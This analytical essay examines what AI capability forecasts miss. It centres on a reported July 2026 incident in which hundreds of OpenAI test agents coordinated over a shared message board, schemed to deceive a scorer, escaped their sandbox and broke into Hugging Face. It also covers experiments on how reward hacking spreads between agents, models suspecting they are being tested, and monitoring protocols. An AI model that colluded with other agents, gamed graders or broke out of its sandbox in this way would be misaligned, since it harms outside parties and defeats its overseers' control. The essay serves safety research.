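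A judgement about which harms are worst fits the evidence better. Anthropic says its 2025 thresholds cover "the most pressing catastrophic risks", and in 2026 it narrowed the weapons threshold towards the largest disasters. Its table no longer includes radiological weapons, the only domain in which Amazon's researchers confirmed uplift. Karnofsky ranked harms similarly in 2016, when he expected to work on misuse and accidents before the economic effects of automation. Forecasters and safety teams may therefore resemble each other partly because both began with a fear of catastrophe, rather than because one group adopted the other's terms. Ahmed and colleagues' history supports that reading, but Anthropic also consulted forecasters, so the two influences can't be separated completely.

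The ranking is defensible, since a pandemic could kill millions of people and leave no chance to correct the mistake. But it does not explain why developers report so little about harms they could measure cheaply. The interviews by Reuel and colleagues are more informative on this point. They found that developers gave such reporting low priority unless it helped customers adopt a product or a rule required it. If reporting on energy use and bias improves once buyers or regulators demand it, with no change in how anyone forecasts AI, then the lack of incentives was a larger obstacle than the vocabulary.

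## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and what capability scores leave out

AI companies test hacking ability far more thoroughly than most social harms. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Measures of ability had given good reason to expect that AI systems would soon be able to do this, but much less indication that they would try, or that hundreds of them would do it together.

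### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. To succeed, the agent has to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it turned off its usual filters against hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer.

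The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. One of the METR employees was Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report had made training compute the unit of AI forecasting.

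On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes for other agents in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

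The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier test runs. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for the site exposed on the internet, and the next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR had an AI system label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' runs. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other runs for about 30.

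OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Its staff had seen earlier signs. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to a test in which agents were using another message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

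The numbers of agents and messages are better established than the motives. METR could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. To read the transcripts, it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. OpenAI could also redact the findings. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

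### What the forecasting measures could have warned of

Training compute could have identified both models as powerful, but it probably could not have shown which one would supply most of the agents in the attack. About 95 percent of them ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Neither company has published how many agents of each model were running, so the 95 percent figure does not show how much more likely the unreleased model was to join the attack.

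Training compute also doesn't measure how long a model works once it is running. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to find the message board and take part. Task difficulty mattered too. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The attack lasted for days, so a long time horizon was a relevant warning, even though horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. But a horizon describes one agent working alone, and METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scorer at work, however long its horizon. Agents on the board left behind scripts that reported on the scorer after they had stopped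 running, and other agents used the reports.

In June, the tests used to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon showed that the model cheated unusually often. The cheating complicated the estimate, but for anyone about to give the model hundreds of impossible tasks, it was a more useful warning than the time horizon itself.

AI R&D acceleration measures speed, and at most it could have shown that safeguards would soon be out of date. The agents did organise something like a research programme, with coordinators, experiments and shared tools. A threshold for automated research covers those skills, but not what agents use them for.

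Capability tests still deserve credit for showing that an attack of this kind was possible. The UK AI Security Institute's estimates for cyber tasks had already shown how fast models' hacking ability was growing. That ability was also necessary for the attack, since a weaker model with the same inclinations would not have escaped its sandbox, the isolated computer OpenAI had given it. Part of the failure lay in how OpenAI used its scores. It ran hacking tests to decide what safeguards a model needed before release, but it did not apply those safeguards during the tests.

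### The same model in a different setting

After the break-in, OpenAI built a propensity test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. The model's training compute is the same in both settings, so a compute threshold would not distinguish between them.

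A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when a company runs many agents. If 2 percent of 20,000 agents attacked outside systems in the less protected setting, that would be 400 agents, compared with four in the better protected one. A single agent started the main message board in July, so four could do a lot of damage if other agents found and followed their notes.

OpenAI also had AI monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitor after studying this incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the test continue after the June alert.

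### How cheating spreads between agents

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents on the board were therefore not a random sample and may have been unusually easy to persuade, which makes the high rate weaker evidence of contagion than it appears.

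Controlled experiments can separate a group's influence from its members' habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. An agent could pass that test only by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading, and the instructions forbade it. Vaid varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work.

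When the team's record listed one cheat as accepted, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Group pressure therefore affects some models more than others, and testing agents alone might not reveal the difference.

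When Vaid added an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still went on to cheat. One plausible explanation is that agents treat a teammate's success as permission. Another is that the cheat shows them a method that works when every honest solution fails. The second explanation fits the rejected cheats better. If a company blocks bad work but lets other agents see it, it may still be teaching them how to do it.

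The results on how far cheating spreads are less alarming. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 percent of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

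Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. But something similar has happened in mathematics. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that shared a library of accepted proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved statement became trivially true. The grading software automatically added the agent's false proofs to the library, and other agents found them when they searched it for good techniques.

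The July agents influenced one another through instructions as well as examples. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents also restrained each other, as when one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But METR searched the transcripts and found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

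### Models that suspect a test

Testing propensity before release is the obvious remedy, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

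Suppose a tester runs 1,000 such cases and sees no misconduct. If all of them are good evidence about ordinary use, the true rate of misconduct is very probably below 0.3 percent. If the tester trusts only the 40 cases in which the model did not mention a possible test, the true rate could be about 7 percent. Even those 40 may not be typical, and a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

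The 96 percent figure makes a good test result less reassuring, but it is not evidence that the model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. A model can also consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it.

In July, knowing that they were being tested on ExploitGym made the agents behave worse. Much of what they did was an attempt to satisfy a scorer they had imagined based on a paper. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort results in either direction. A model may behave unusually well if it expects to be graded on its conduct, or cheat if it expects to be graded on finding a flag.

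Real incidents avoid some of this problem because they show what models did in situations not designed to test their conduct. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. These logs and investigations would provide evidence about propensity that no benchmark can, but only after something has gone wrong.

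### High averages and inconsistent answers

Capability scores also leave out reliability. An average score can hide failures that matter when a system runs thousands of times. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote the 544 questions of *Humanity's First Exam* to be easy for people, starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question.

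The failure rate is thus between 2 and 4 percent by the first standard and 14 percent by the second. Neither figure predicts how often a model fails in ordinary use, since the researchers chose material that is difficult for models, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the gap between the two shows how much a score depends on the standard a tester uses. One success may be enough for a forecaster who wants to know whether a model can do something, but someone who has to trust the model with a password needs to know how often it fails.

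In July, the agents as a group pursued the wrong aim for days with considerable skill, though many of them made mistakes. Inconsistency was not the main problem, and making such agents more reliable without changing their aims could have made the attack worse.

### When a safety score measures ability

Researchers had already noticed that safety tests and capability tests could be hard to tell apart. For *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, led from the Center for AI Safety, collected many language models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

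Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. One was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. A company could train a larger model in the usual way, see its TruthfulQA score rise and present this as progress in safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. Measures of social bias, however, had little relation to ability, and more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, where a safe model should know less.

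The choice of formula could matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. A model that is 50 percent confident and right half the time scores 0.25. A model that is 90 percent confident and right nine times in ten scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated closely with ability, while a measure of calibration error alone did not.

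"Safetywashing" concluded that safety research should aim at goals that researchers can separate empirically from general ability. This rule is good for deciding what counts as a safety advance but poor for deciding what makes a system safe, because a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes as a result of being more able is still safer in that respect.

Later experiments show that propensity can be separated from ability, but not completely. OpenAI's hundredfold difference came from changing a model's setting, and Vaid changed agents' behaviour by editing what they saw, without changing the models. But ability can still affect a test of propensity. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues, who warned that an agent may copy few cheats because it cannot carry them out. A weak model would then look well behaved, and its score would get worse as it became more capable. Opus 5.5 is a more convincing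 case of restraint because it identified the fault and reported it.

### Measures of behaviour and their consequences

Defenders of the field can reply that it has already moved beyond capability scores. METR has begun testing whether monitors catch agents that carry out hidden side tasks. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy includes a threshold for AI systems that could commit high-stakes sabotage. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and deceive. The threshold depends partly on the setting, since the same model is more dangerous with more access. But it still describes what a system could do if it were inclined to, and Anthropic leaves the evidence about inclination to its risk reports.

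OpenAI went further after the break-in and now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. The company therefore uses capability to choose which models to monitor, then responds to how they behave. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

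| Measure | Trend | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of attacks outside the task | None published | None published | None stated |
| OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning | Misconduct rose during one training run | A severe alert that staff cannot dismiss within 30 minutes | Staff pause the activity |
| Anthropic's row on sabotage | None | Described in words | Analysis in risk reports |
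| Vaid's group experiments | None | None | None |

The trend in the table is the closest thing to a forecast of propensity. OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system had become more common as training went on, as had serious unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI plotted these rates only after the break-in, but a company that plotted them during training could anticipate such problems.

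The largest consequences also followed the break-in rather than a capability score. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators warned on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one.

Turning alerts into a trend that outsiders could extrapolate would take more than counting them, because

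alerts = agent runs × rate of misconduct × share of misconduct the monitor catches.

If 1 percent of 100,000 runs involve misconduct and the monitor catches 40 percent of it, the company gets 400 alerts. If the company then halves the misconduct and doubles the share it catches, it still gets 400 alerts, and an outsider would see no improvement. To distinguish a change in misconduct from a change in detection, the company has to plant known cases of misconduct and publish how many its monitor finds. METR's side tasks are a start on that measurement, though planted cases may be easier to catch than the ones agents devise themselves.
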